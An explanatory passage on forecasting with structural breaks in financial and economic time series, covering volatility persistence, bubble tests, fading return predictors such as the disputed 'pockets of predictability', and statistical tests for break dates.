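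A fall like this is weaker evidence of breaks than it looks, and the cryptocurrency study presents its comparison as descriptive only. Even if there were no breaks and shocks had a half-life of 69 days, one burst of volatility could last for much of a 200-day segment, and the estimated constant would absorb part of it. Estimated persistence would then fall no matter where the analyst cut the sample. Cutting at dates when volatility visibly changed makes the fall larger.

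Forecasts of later data are a better test, because splitting the sample too finely should make them worse. Klaassen used almost twenty years of daily dollar exchange rates against the pound, the mark and the yen. Standard GARCH forecasts were too high in volatile periods, as one would expect if the model overstated persistence. A GARCH model that switches between two volatility regimes removed this error and had a significantly lower mean squared forecast error one day and ten days ahead.

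Rapach and Strauss (2008), in *Structural breaks and GARCH models of exchange rate volatility*, tested eight US dollar exchange rates over 1980–2005 and found significant breaks in the variance of seven. GARCH parameters estimated on the subsamples between breaks often differed substantially. From simulated real-time forecasts, they conclude that allowing for breaks almost always helps. No single method of doing so stood out as reliable, and they recommend combining forecasts from several, since forecasters are unsure when breaks happened and how large they were.

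These results held up when Hasanov, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *Structural breaks and GARCH models of exchange rate volatility*, repeated the exercise with recent data, different software and other measures of accuracy. The models with breaks forecast better at every horizon and on every measure. Shares have similar breaks. Rapach, Strauss and Wohar (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Return Volatility in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, found several variance breaks between 1989 and 2006 in almost all of eleven US return series (the S&P 500 and ten sector indices).

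Fitting only to recent data does not always improve forecasts, however. In the simulations of *Adaptive pointwise estimation in time-inhomogeneous conditional heteroscedasticity models* (2009), the estimate of β drifted towards one as soon as the sample contained a break. A simpler model without β, fitted only to recent data, forecast better than the pooled GARCH model shortly after most of the breaks, but slightly worse over the whole simulation.

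*Long memory versus structural breaks in modeling and forecasting realized volatility* (2010) finds that breaks partly explain the persistence of volatility in three exchange rates among the dollar, mark and yen. A model with breaks gave the best forecasts if the forecaster knew when future breaks would come. Without that knowledge, the robust choice was a long-memory model, in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly. This held even when breaks had generated the data and the long-memory model therefore described the process wrongly.

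### When an inflated slope protects the forecast

If the fitted mean is m̂ and the current mean is m₂, the wrong mean adds an average error of (1 − φ̂ʰ)(m₂ − m̂) to a forecast h periods ahead, where φ̂ is the fitted slope. This error disappears as φ̂ approaches one, because the forecast then repeats the latest value, as a random walk forecast does, and that value already reflects the new regime. A missed shift therefore distorts both the mean and the slope, but the distorted slope offsets much of the error from the wrong mean.

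Castle and colleagues use this argument to explain why a pooled autoregression may do little harm when the shift happened well before the forecast origin. They apply it to monthly UK output, where the plain AR(1) fitted the 2020 lockdowns badly but gave far better forecasts than the version that marked the shifts.

The protection was only partial in that case. The estimated slope was 0.80 (standard error 0.13), so a fifth of any error in the mean would pass into a forecast one month ahead. All the forecasts in the comparison were made one month ahead, each starting from the latest actual figure. Five months ahead, about two-thirds of the error would pass into the forecast.

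The reason the marked version failed depends on the kind of shift. A term that moves the level at the break date is enough after a direct shift. But in an induced shift, a change of slope has moved the mean, so a level term at the right date still leaves one compromise slope for both regimes.

In the earlier AR(1) example, the intercept is 1 and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the mean rises from 2 to 4. Ignoring shocks, the first four values after the break are 2.50, 2.88, 3.16 and 3.37. A forecaster who identifies the break but keeps the slope at 0.5 will estimate a new intercept of about 1.66 from these values, which implies a mean of 3.32. The model therefore treats the series as having reached its new mean when it is still rising. Its forecast for five periods ahead is 3.32, against an average outcome of 3.85. Repeating the last value, 3.37, gives a slightly better forecast.

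To tell the two kinds apart, Castle and colleagues first search for level shifts with an automated method called step-indicator saturation. For each shift they find, they add a second term, the step indicator multiplied by the previous value, which lets the slope change at the same date. A selection procedure then keeps the terms the data support. A shift was probably direct if the procedure keeps its level term, and probably induced if it keeps the slope term.

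They tried this on simulated series of 45 observations, with breaks after the 30th and the 40th, so the last regime has only five observations. The table gives the one-step-ahead RMSFE, averaged over 10,000 simulations, when the shocks have a standard deviation of 1. In the column for the true model, the forecaster knows the form and dates of the breaks and has to estimate only the parameters.

| What changes | True model | Pooled AR(1) | Level shifts marked | Level and slope allowed to change |
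|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Slope 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.9 | 1.22 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 1.53 |
| Slope 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| Intercept 5, then 3, then 5 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Intercept 5, then 0, then 5 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

Allowing only the level to change clearly beats the pooled fit in one row, where the shift is direct and very large. It does worse than the pooled fit in both rows where the slope changes. The pooled fit does well when the last regime has a slope of 0.5, because the series then settles within a few periods, but badly when the slope returns to 0.9 and the series is still far from its mean. Apart from the true model, which no forecaster knows, allowing both the level and the slope to change forecasts best when the slope goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and back. It is not the best in the other rows, but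 its RMSFE never exceeds 1.55, whereas the pooled fit reaches 2.45 and allowing only the level to change reaches 3.45.

The slope terms did not fix the forecasts for UK output, but dropping all the lasting shifts and treating March and April 2020 as one-off falls of about 7% and 21% did. The estimated slope was then 0.79, almost the same as in the pooled fit, with a much smaller standard error of 0.04. Castle and colleagues conclude that the dynamics had not changed, and that modelling often requires judgement. They chose those months using a separate analysis of the pandemic, which a forecaster at the end of 2020 would have had to produce without hindsight.

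Their two longer examples give mixed results. For UK wage growth, they estimated a model on data from 1862 to 2009 and forecast 2010–2018. Ignoring the shifts gave a root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) of 1.89 percentage points. Marking them cut the typical error within the sample from 3.8% to 2.6% but raised the RMSFE to 3.36. Letting the effect of past inflation change around the 1970s oil crisis lowered the RMSFE to 2.59, which was still worse than ignoring every break. A plain autoregression beat all three, with an RMSFE of 1.68.

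For UK unemployment, the root mean squared forecast error was 0.67 points for the pooled model, which has no shifts, and 0.65 with level shifts marked. It fell to 0.40 when the slope could also change in 1974, decades before the forecasts. Differences in estimated persistence, measured by the sum of the coefficients on the previous two years' unemployment, help explain the improvement. The sum is 0.87 in the pooled model and 0.72 with only the level shifts marked. With the slope change, it is 0.66 up to 1974 and 0.89 afterwards. The pooled model's high persistence was therefore roughly right for the current regime, and marking only the level shifts lowered it too much.

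## Bubbles and predictors that stop working

Speculative prices can climb for months and then fall much faster. The variables that seem to forecast them also tend to stop working.

### A trend line through a boom and a fall

Suppose a share starts at 100 and its log price rises by 1% a day for 60 days, which takes the price to 182. The log price then falls by 2% a day for 20 days, which takes the price to 122. A straight line fitted to the log price over all 80 days slopes upward by 0.52% a day, even though the price has fallen for the last 20 days.

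| Forecast made on day 80 | Starts from | Daily change | Price on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend line | 170 | +0.52% | 189 |
| Random walk with drift | 122 | +0.25% | 128 |
| Fall continues | 122 | −2% | 82 |

If the fall continues, the trend forecast will be more than twice the actual price. The slope is wrong because it averages the boom with the fall, and the starting point is wrong because the trend line is at 170 on day 80, when the share price is 122. The total error in logs is 0.83, of which 0.50 comes from the slope and 0.33 from the starting point.

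The random walk avoids the second error because it starts from the last price. Its drift is the pooled mean return, (60 × 1 − 20 × 2)/80 = 0.25% a day. This still has the wrong sign, and the forecast is 57% too high.

The trend forecast starts from the wrong price whether or not the fall continues. If the boom resumed on day 81, the price would be 149 on day 100, and the forecast would still be 27% too high. A straight trend line makes sense only for a series that returns to the line after each departure, and share prices generally do not.

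### Why bubbles grow explosively

In an AR(1) with a slope slightly above one, the effect of a shock grows over time, and economists call such an autoregression explosive. At a slope of 1.03, the effect doubles in about 23 periods.

In theory, the overpriced part of a share's price should follow an autoregression with a slope above one while a bubble lasts. Suppose a share's future dividends are worth 100 but it trades at 120. A buyer who wants a return of 0.5% a month needs the extra 20 to be worth 20.10 next month on average. If there is a 2% chance each month that the extra part vanishes, it must reach 20.51 in the months when it survives, because 0.98 × 20.51 = 20.10. The slope is then 20.51 / 20, or about 1.026.

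Even a forecaster who knows all this gains little. Over a year the bubble has a 78% chance of surviving, which would raise the extra 20 to 27, and a 22% chance of bursting, which would reduce it to zero. The average is 21.2, which is just 20 plus the ordinary return. This forecast has the lowest mean squared forecast error, but it will not be close to the outcome in either case.

Constant percentage growth is explosive in the price but not in its logarithm. If a share gains 1% every day, regressing its price on the previous day's price gives a slope of 1.01, while its log price rises in equal steps, as a random walk with drift does on average. Researchers therefore usually test log prices or the price-dividend ratio.

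### How the bubble tests work

A test on the whole sample can easily miss a bubble that has burst. Suppose a series starts at 1 and grows by 3% a month for 40 months, to 3.26. A least-squares regression of each month's value on the previous month's, with an intercept, gives a slope of exactly 1.03. If the series drops back to 1 in the next month, the estimated slope falls to 0.85, which describes a series that returns quickly to its mean. George Evans made this objection to the early bubble tests in 1991.

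Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, deal with it by repeating the test as each observation arrives:

1. Take an initial stretch of data and regress the change in the log price on its previous level, with some lagged changes. The coefficient on the level is the slope minus one.
2. Divide the coefficient by its standard error. This is the statistic from the Dickey–Fuller test, but here a large value is evidence of a slope above one.
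3. Add one observation, calculate the statistic again, and continue to the end of the sample.
4. Compare the largest of these statistics with the values it would take if the series were a random walk. If it is too large, conclude that there was an explosive episode somewhere in the sample.
5. Date the start of the episode to the first month in which the statistic exceeds its critical value, and the end to the month in which it falls back below.

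The ordinary test, applied to the full sample of Nasdaq share prices from 1973 to 2005, detects no explosive growth. The recursive version does, and it dates the start to mid-1995. That was more than a year before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices.

The signal would have been little use to someone deciding when to sell, though. The Nasdaq index first closed above 1,000 in July 1995, peaked above 5,000 in March 2000, and fell to about 1,110 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002. An investor who sold at the first signal could never have bought the index back at a lower price.

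The 2011 method can miss a second bubble because every window starts at the first observation and so contains the first boom and crash. The crash lowers the estimated slope, as in the example above. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, also vary the start of the window. For each month they calculate the statistic over every window that ends in that month, subject to a minimum length, and keep the largest value. Some of those windows begin after the first crash, so the crash doesn't affect them.

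They applied this procedure to the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500 over the 1,680 months from January 1871 to December 2010. Their rule sets the minimum window at a share 0.01 + 1.8/√T of a sample of T observations, which is about 90 months here, so the procedure involves more than a million regressions. It identifies the boom before the crash of 1929, the mid-1950s, the months before the crash of October 1987, and the dot-com bubble from late 1995 to 2001. The 2011 method found far fewer episodes in the same data.

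### False alarms and objections

Even if there was never a bubble, checking every month at the 5% level would produce around 80 false signals in about 1,590 checks. Neighbouring months share most of their data, so the false signals come in clusters that look like bubble episodes. Phillips and colleagues recommend ignoring any episode shorter than log T, or about seven months in this sample.

Their method also gives short signals in 1974 and early 2009, when share prices were falling steeply. Accelerating rises and accelerating falls both have a slope above one, so an analyst has to look at the chart to tell a bubble from a panic.

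Changes in volatility are a more serious problem. The critical values are based on a random walk whose steps have a constant typical size. If volatility rises partway through the sample, a few large steps in the same direction can look like acceleration. Harvey, Leybourne, Sollis and Taylor showed in 2016 that this can make the 2011 test signal bubbles much too often. They propose calculating the critical values from simulated series with the same pattern of volatility as the data.

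Monschang and Wilfling reported in 2021 that bubble tests can also miss realistic simulated bubbles most of the time. In 45 years of Nasdaq data, the dates the tests gave for bubbles depended on how often the analyst sampled the price.

Another objection is that the price-dividend ratio can rise sharply without a bubble. In a simple valuation model, the ratio equals 1/(r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. If dividends grow at 4% a year and the required return falls from 8% to 6%, the ratio doubles from 25 to 50. As it climbs to the new level, it may pass the test for explosive growth. Smith's estimates have the US equity premium falling from 1951 onwards, so the mid-1950s episode could be partly a location shift of this kind. The distinction matters for forecasting because the ratio should stay high after a location shift but collapse after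 a bubble.

### Return predictors that fade

The other approach is to forecast returns from a variable that investors can already observe. The usual model is

rₜ₊₁ = a + bxₜ + eₜ₊₁

where r is the return on shares above that of a safe asset and x is the predictor, such as the dividend-price ratio or the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). The benchmark is the average of all past returns.

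Goyal and Welch tested the predictors that earlier studies had recommended, and reported in 2008 that most had forecast poorly for thirty years. Rossi notes that many of those models had done well before then, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, but no longer beat the historical average. Rossi's charts, based on twenty-year rolling windows, show that the predictors worked only in certain periods. Forecasts from the ratio of book value to market value fit the mid-1950s well, and those from the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds predicted some of the upturns of the mid-1970s, but both missed the large falls of the early 2000s.

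Campbell and Thompson replied in the same year that many of the predictors do beat the average if the forecaster rules out implausible results, such as a negative expected premium or a coefficient with the wrong sign. The gains were small but large enough to matter to an investor. But in 2024 Goyal, Welch and Zafirov examined 29 variables from papers published after Goyal and Welch's first study, and found that these newer predictors had fared little better than the old. More than a third were no longer significant even within the sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly on new data, leaving about ten that passed both tests.

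Two studies from 2006 tested for breaks in the coefficients. Rapach and Wohar found strong evidence of breaks in five of eight models of quarterly S&P 500 returns since the Second World War, and some evidence in the other three. Paye and Timmermann found instability in the great majority of the countries they examined. The breaks came at different times in different countries, and in most countries returns were less predictable after the latest break than before.

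A predictor can also appear to stop working when nothing has changed, because returns are noisy. Suppose a predictor always explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns. After n months, the expected t-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) is about √(0.005n), so it takes 800 months, or 67 years, to reach 2. Over a decade it averages about 0.8, so the estimated coefficient will have the wrong sign in more than one decade in five. Breaks that arrive about once a decade, as Smith and Timmermann estimated for individual US stocks, would leave too little data in each regime to measure the coefficient well.

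### The dispute over pockets of predictability

If predictors work only for short periods, a forecaster could try to use them only during those periods. *Pockets of Predictability* (Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023) proposed a way to do this with daily US returns.

Their method has two stages. In the first, they estimate the regression on about the last two and a half years of data, with weights that decline with age. An observation halfway back counts for 75% as much as yesterday's. In the second, they check whether the regression has recently been beating the historical average. For each day they calculate

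(return − historical average)² − (return − model forecast)²

which is positive when the model came closer. They fit a line to about a year of these differences, and if the value for the next day is positive, they call it part of a pocket and use the model. Otherwise they use the historical average.

The term spread clearly predicted returns in seven pockets over 63 years, each lasting between four months and two years and together covering 15% of the sample. Returns were essentially unpredictable outside these pockets, and over the full sample the model did no better than the average. A strategy that combined several predictors earned an alpha, or return beyond what its market exposure would explain, of 6.4% a year.

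The result depended partly on a programming error. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Pockets of Predictability*, found that the code for the second stage used data from before and after each date, so the method chose its pockets partly using the model's future performance. They conclude that correcting the error invalidates most of the original findings.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, admit the error, which came from a function left over from an earlier version of the analysis. They point out that the return forecasts themselves used only past data, so the error affects whether anyone could have spotted the pockets at the time, but not necessarily whether they existed. The corrected code produces many very short pockets, some only one day long. To make the method more stable, they propose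 shrinking the forecasts to at most a third of their original size, trimming extreme values, and ignoring pockets shorter than 21 trading days.

With these changes, strategies based on single predictors earned alphas of between 2.7% and 5.5% a year. The number of pockets rose to 20 for the term spread and 54 for the dividend-price ratio. Simulations suggested that most of these could be due to chance, leaving seven for the term spread and eleven for the dividend-price ratio. In the simulations, pockets are judged by their total predictability from start to finish, which an investor learns only when the pocket is over.

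The repair also introduced new choices. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, identified nine such decisions and ran all 19,440 combinations of the alternatives they considered plausible. Most forecast no better than the historical average at the 5% significance level. Some choices that look minor had large effects on the alpha of one combined strategy:

| Version | Alpha per year |
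|---|---|
| As revised in 2024 | 4.51% |
| Fit a trend to the differences, as in the original paper | 1.65% |
| Scale forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero | 1.05% |

Some of the 19,440 versions combine choices that nobody would make together, so the share that fail is not the probability that the idea is wrong. But the table suggests that dropping the trend did matter to Farmer and colleagues' results, although they had described it as unimportant.

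The timing of the gains is a bigger concern for a forecaster today. Before 1990, most versions of the method beat the historical average. From 1990 to 2016, the test statistics were roughly half as large and mostly no longer significant. Trading costs of 0.1% left no significant alpha in that later period, and costs of 0.05% were enough to reduce the strategies' return per unit of risk to that of holding the market.

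A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Daily Returns Predictability*, repeats the analysis on data from 1926 to 2024. The original code again gives a few long, strong pockets. Dating the pockets in real time gives more of them, but they are shorter and the predictors explain much less of the returns within them.

### Did traders remove the patterns, or were they chance?

Traders may have removed the patterns by exploiting them. Rossi cites a 1999 finding by Sullivan, Timmermann and White that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. The rival explanation is data snooping, in which researchers pick out predictors that worked only by luck.

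Both explanations imply that a predictor will do worse after publication, but they differ about the years just before. A predictor that worked only by chance should fail as soon as the researcher's sample ends. If traders remove the pattern after reading about it, it should last until the research is published. McLean and Pontiff used this difference in 2016 to study 97 variables that researchers had used to pick individual stocks. Compared with the original sample, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. By this estimate, chance explains at most 26 percentage points of the decline, and trading by people who knew of the research explains about 32.

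That estimate concerns the choice between stocks, where a trader can buy one group and sell another. Forecasting the whole market is riskier, since a trader who is right on average can still lose money for years, so competition may remove patterns more slowly there. There is also stronger evidence that predictors of the whole market appeared to work only by chance. Cakici and colleagues cite a study by Hollstein and colleagues of 81 countries, with up to 145 years of data, in which most of the standard predictors forecast poorly on new data. If the patterns in American data had been real and traders had then removed them, the predictors would probably have worked for longer in markets where fewer traders used them.

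The decline in the pockets after 1990 fits either account. In the late 1980s, economists published much of the early work on predictors such as the dividend-price ratio and the term spread, and traders could have begun to use it then. But the data used to choose those predictors also ended then, so any that had worked only by chance would have begun to fail at about the same time.

Farmer and colleagues argue that pockets can persist even when traders know about them. In their explanation, investors are slow to revise their expectations of company profits, so prices drift after news instead of adjusting at once. The pockets depend on the order in which shocks arrive, which never repeats exactly, so traders have no fixed pattern to learn. Farmer and colleagues also show that their return forecasts are correlated with the later errors of professional forecasters of economic growth and unemployment.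 The correlation remains after the correction to the code and supports slow expectations as a source of predictability, but the weak results since 1990 suggest that investors cannot count on profiting from it.

A predictor can also fail because the market has changed. In *Bitcoin Price Regime Shifts*, Pakštaitė, Filatovas and colleagues (2025) examined 16 possible influences on the daily price of Bitcoin between June 2016 and December 2024. In the early years the price moved mainly with trading volume and with the "halvings" that periodically cut the supply of new coins. Later it had stronger links to exchange rates and major share indices. The researchers connect this change to the arrival of large financial institutions and to events such as the 2024 approval of US exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. A forecaster who still relied on the halvings would have been using a real but outdated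 relationship.

The evidence for that shift is inconclusive. The estimation procedure failed to converge in 18 of its 96 runs, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that economic variables were not enough to forecast Bitcoin reliably on new data. The model also explains Bitcoin's price, not its return. Bitcoin and the main US share indices both rose strongly over these years, and two series that trend upwards can look related even when neither helps to forecast the other.

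## Testing past data for breaks

Forecasters who suspect a break can test for it in past data. Most tests compare how well a model fits with and without a break, and detect one if allowing for it improves the fit by more than chance normally would. On price data these tests often miss breaks large enough to ruin a forecast, and they also produce false positives.

### A known date

The econometrician Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. For a model with k parameters and a sample of T observations, it works as follows:

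1. Fit the model to the whole sample and add up the squared errors. Call the total S.
2. Fit the model separately to the data before and after the date, and add up the squared errors of each fit. Call these totals S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (T − 2k)].

Fitting each period separately always leaves a smaller total squared error than one fit to both, because each fit adapts to its own data. The numerator of F is the reduction in squared error per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise variance. If there was no break, F averages about 1 and exceeds its 5% critical value one time in twenty.

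The test can miss the break in the share whose average daily return fell from +0.2% to −0.1% after day 150, with a volatility of 1%. If the sample averages equal the true ones, the two separate fits leave a total squared error of about 198 and the pooled fit leaves 201.4. F is therefore about 3.4, below the 5% critical value of 3.9, so the test does not detect the break, even though the pooled forecast for the next 30 days is 6.75 percentage points too high. Sample averages vary by chance, and over many such samples the test would detect the break about 45% of the time.

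A test for a break on a chosen date can give a significant result even if the break happened on another date. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, give the example of research into whether the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. A change in the middle of one chairman's term would also make the periods under the two chairmen differ, so researchers could wrongly attribute the break to the change of chairman.

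The critical value of 3.9 applies only if the analyst chooses the break date without looking at the data. An analyst who looks at a chart and tests the date where the series seems to change has already searched many dates. In a long series with no break, the largest Chow statistic across dates in the middle 70% of the sample exceeds the ordinary critical value about 43% of the time.

### An unknown date

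Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that an analyst who does not know the break date should calculate the F statistic for every candidate date and use the largest. This is called the sup-F statistic ("sup" is short for supremum, or maximum). Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large it tends to be when there is no break.

The search usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample, because a candidate date near either end would leave few observations on one side, and a single extreme return could then produce a large statistic. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected critical values. For one parameter, the 5% value is 8.68 when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample and 9.71 for the middle 90%.

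In the share example, the largest statistic would have to exceed 8.68 instead of 3.9. The statistic at the true break date exceeds 8.68 in only about 13% of samples. If the analyst knows the date, the test has an even chance of detecting the break once the new regime has lasted about 61 days. With a critical value of 8.68, the regime must last about 270 days.

A model with more parameters needs a higher critical value, because each extra parameter lets the second fit adapt more closely to noise. Hansen tested a seven-parameter forecasting model of US output on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72.

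### Several breaks

Long price series may contain several breaks. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for this case. For a given number of breaks, they choose the dates that minimize the total squared error of a model with separate parameters in each regime.

Trying every combination of break dates would take too long, because there are about 2.5 billion ways to place five breaks in 200 observations. But the combinations share segments, and a sample of 200 has only 20,100 possible segments. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, therefore calculate the squared error of each segment once and build up the best combination step by step. For example, the best placement of two breaks up to day 120 consists of the best placement of one break up to some earlier day, plus one more segment. The computer tries each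 earlier day and keeps the one that gives the lowest total squared error.

The analyst must also set a minimum length for a regime. The common choice is 15% of the sample, which allows at most five breaks. In four years of daily data, this minimum is about seven months. The crash in US shares in early 2020 took about five weeks from peak to trough, so the method could not treat it as a separate regime.

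Adding a break always reduces the squared error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. The usual procedure first tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and continues until a test finds no further break. Casini and Perron warn that this procedure often stops too early, especially if the series returns to its old regime.

Suppose a series has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for 100 periods, 0.5 for the next 100 and 0 again for the last 100. Any single split groups at least part of the middle stretch with an outer one. The statistic for one break is about 4, far below 8.68, so the procedure stops without finding a break. The statistic for two breaks is about 8.3, above its 5% critical value of 7.2.

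Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which computes a statistic for each number of breaks from one to five and takes the largest. In simulations it detects breaks almost as often as a test that assumes the correct number. If it detects any, the analyst can use the step-by-step tests to decide how many there are.

Each test in the sequence can also give a false alarm. Boldea and Hall suggest testing at the 1% level at each of five steps, so that the whole procedure gives a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. The stricter level makes small breaks even harder to find.

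### Running totals of forecast errors

Another approach looks for a run of errors in one direction. Robert Brown, James Durbin and James Evans published the best-known version in 1975, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test:

1. Estimate the model on the first few observations and forecast the next one.
2. Divide the forecast error by its expected standard deviation.
3. Add the new observation to the sample, re-estimate, and repeat to the end.
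4. Add up the errors as they arrive. Report a break if the total crosses a boundary that widens over time.

If the parameters stay the same, positive and negative forecast errors (actual minus forecast) tend to cancel. After a fall in the mean, the forecasts are too high, so the running total of the errors drifts downward.

In the share example, the total drifts by about −13 on average over the 50 days after the break. Even without a break, the total has a standard deviation of about 14 by day 200, and the 5% boundary is at ±40. For the total to reach the boundary by day 200 on average, the average daily return would have to fall by about one percentage point, more than three times as far as it does in the example.

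In *Use of Cumulative Sums of Squares for Retrospective Detection of Changes of Variance* (1994), Carla Inclán and George Tiao applied a similar idea to volatility. Their algorithm compares the share of the sum of squared returns accumulated by each day with the share of days that have passed. If volatility is constant, the two should stay close.

Suppose volatility is 1% for 150 days and 2% for the next 50. The first 150 days make up 75% of the sample but only 43% of the sum of squared returns. The test multiplies the largest gap between these shares, 0.32, by the square root of half the sample size to get 3.2, far above the 5% critical value of about 1.36. Doubled volatility is therefore easy to detect in a sample where the test for the mean usually misses a damaging change.

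To find several changes, the algorithm splits the sample at the date of the largest gap and tests each part again. It continues until no part shows a significant gap, then rechecks each date using only the data between the dates on either side. *ICSS* (Köstlmeier, 2021), the documentation for a software version, reports results comparable to those of slower methods for series of 200 observations or more. That comparison is for independent observations, which daily returns are not, because large moves tend to follow large moves.

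### A step at every date

Step-indicator saturation, which Castle and colleagues used on UK output, allows for a change of level at every date. A step indicator equals 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, so its coefficient measures the change in level at that date. A series of 200 observations has about 200 candidate indicators, too many for one regression. The software therefore adds them in blocks, keeps those that are statistically significant, and then tests the kept indicators together.

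The method does not require the analyst to choose a minimum regime length or a maximum number of breaks, and it can find breaks near either end of the sample. The analyst sets a strict significance level to limit false alarms. If nothing changed, a 1% level would keep about two of 200 indicators by chance, and a 0.1% level would keep about one indicator in every five such series. Castle and colleagues usually choose a strict level to find only large breaks. At 0.1%, the method would detect the fall in the share's average return in about 7% of samples, even if it considered the correct date.

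Prices also contain outliers, so analysts often add a second set of indicators that each equal 1 on a single day. In *Historical Volatility Fluctuations of Bitcoin*, Mohamed, Ismail and Ali (2025) estimated Bitcoin's daily volatility with a GARCH model and applied indicators for outliers, steps and changes of trend. In about ten years of data, they found 31 steps and 74 trend changes using normally distributed shocks in the GARCH model, and 26 steps and 83 trend changes using a fat-tailed distribution, which makes extreme returns more common.

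Either count means a change about every five weeks, so the changes are unlikely to mark lasting regimes. Indicators fitted to a GARCH model's volatility estimates will fit many ordinary jumps in those estimates as steps and the slow declines that follow as trends.

Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, replace the significance tests with probabilities. Before seeing the data, they give each candidate step a 50% chance of being exactly zero. They assume that any non-zero step is probably large, and in their simulations they give it only a 1% chance of being smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The method then uses the data to update these probabilities and reports a break if a step's probability of being non-zero ends above 50%.

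When a break is gradual or hard to date, its probability may be spread over neighbouring dates, with none reaching 50%. The method can then calculate the probability that at least one break occurred within a window of two or three periods. The threshold is higher for wider windows, about 67% for two periods and 83% for three.

On simulated groups of ten series, each with 30 observations, the Bayesian method and the usual selection procedure performed about equally well when four of the series had a break. When eight had breaks, including four that had two each, the usual procedure became much less accurate, even for breaks larger than three standard deviations, while the Bayesian method remained accurate.

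Konrad and colleagues designed the method to evaluate climate policies, and their simulations used noise of constant size. The volatility of daily returns changes over time, and breaks in their average are usually much smaller than one standard deviation. Because the method assumes that breaks are large, it would miss most of them.

### Why price data cause false alarms

Chow's formula assumes that the noise has the same variance before and after the date being tested. Suppose the average return never changes but volatility doubles for the last 50 of 200 days. The average of those 50 returns is much less precise than the formula assumes, so the test falsely detects a break in the mean about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In simulations in *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (2025), tests that assumed constant variance gave too many false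 alarms, and the excess grew with the sample size. Versions that allowed for changing variance had false-alarm rates close to the intended level.

The usual correction is a Wald statistic that estimates the variance separately on each side of the date. It can still perform badly in small samples. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations for each of several cases. Each value depended on the previous one, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on another predictor. The table shows how often two versions of the test indicated a break in the coefficients at the 5% level.

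| What changes halfway through the sample | Variance-robust test | Two-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Only volatility, which quadruples | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Only volatility, which halves | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Small rise in the intercept | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Large rise in the intercept | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Large rise in the intercept, and volatility quadruples | 58.5% | 69.2% |

In the first three rows the coefficients do not change, so every reported break is a false alarm. The two-step test first looks for a break in the size of the errors. If it finds one, it rescales the data so that the errors have the same variance throughout, then repeats the test on the coefficients. The two-step test roughly halves the false alarms in the first row and finds more of the real breaks in the last row.

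False alarms also make forecasts worse. When nothing had changed, fitting the model only to data after each reported break raised the mean squared forecast error by 12% with the robust test and by 5% with the two-step test. When the intercept rose and volatility quadrupled, acting on the robust test raised the error by 20%, even though the break was real. The later data were so noisy that they gave poor estimates of the new coefficients.

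Persistence causes a similar problem. In an AR(1) with a slope of 0.5, neighbouring values are correlated, so 100 observations contain about as much information on the mean as 33 independent ones. When the mean has not changed, a Chow test that does not correct for this still finds a change about 26% of the time. The problem is worse for the dividend-price ratio and volatility than for returns, which are less persistent.

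The remedy that Boldea and Hall recommend is a bootstrap, a simulation that replaces the published critical values with ones suited to the data:

1. Fit the model to the whole sample, with no break, and keep the errors.
2. Multiply each error by +1 or −1 at random.
3. Add the errors back to the model's fitted values to make an artificial series without a break.
4. Calculate the largest test statistic for this series.
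5. Repeat 400 to 1,000 times, and see how often the artificial series give a larger statistic than the real one.

Every error keeps its date and size, so the artificial series are volatile in the same periods as the real one. Harvey and colleagues' correction for bubble tests uses the same idea. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that this kind of bootstrap worked well across many simulated processes, including persistent ones, whereas Andrews's critical values did poorly with persistence and changing variance.

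The choice of critical values can reverse a conclusion. In Hansen's test on US output, the published critical values imply that a statistic as large as 27 would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time. A bootstrap estimated this probability at 10.6%, so the break in the coefficients was no longer significant. The evidence for a fall in the variance of the errors after 1983 was strong under both methods.

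Fat tails and volatility clusters affect variance tests most. Inclán and Tiao's critical value of 1.36 assumes independent, normally distributed returns. If returns are independent but follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed model for returns, the test reports a change in variance in about 75% of long samples that have none. Clustering alone has a similar effect, with a false-alarm rate of about 77% for a GARCH(1,1) model with normal shocks, α = 0.05 and β = 0.90.

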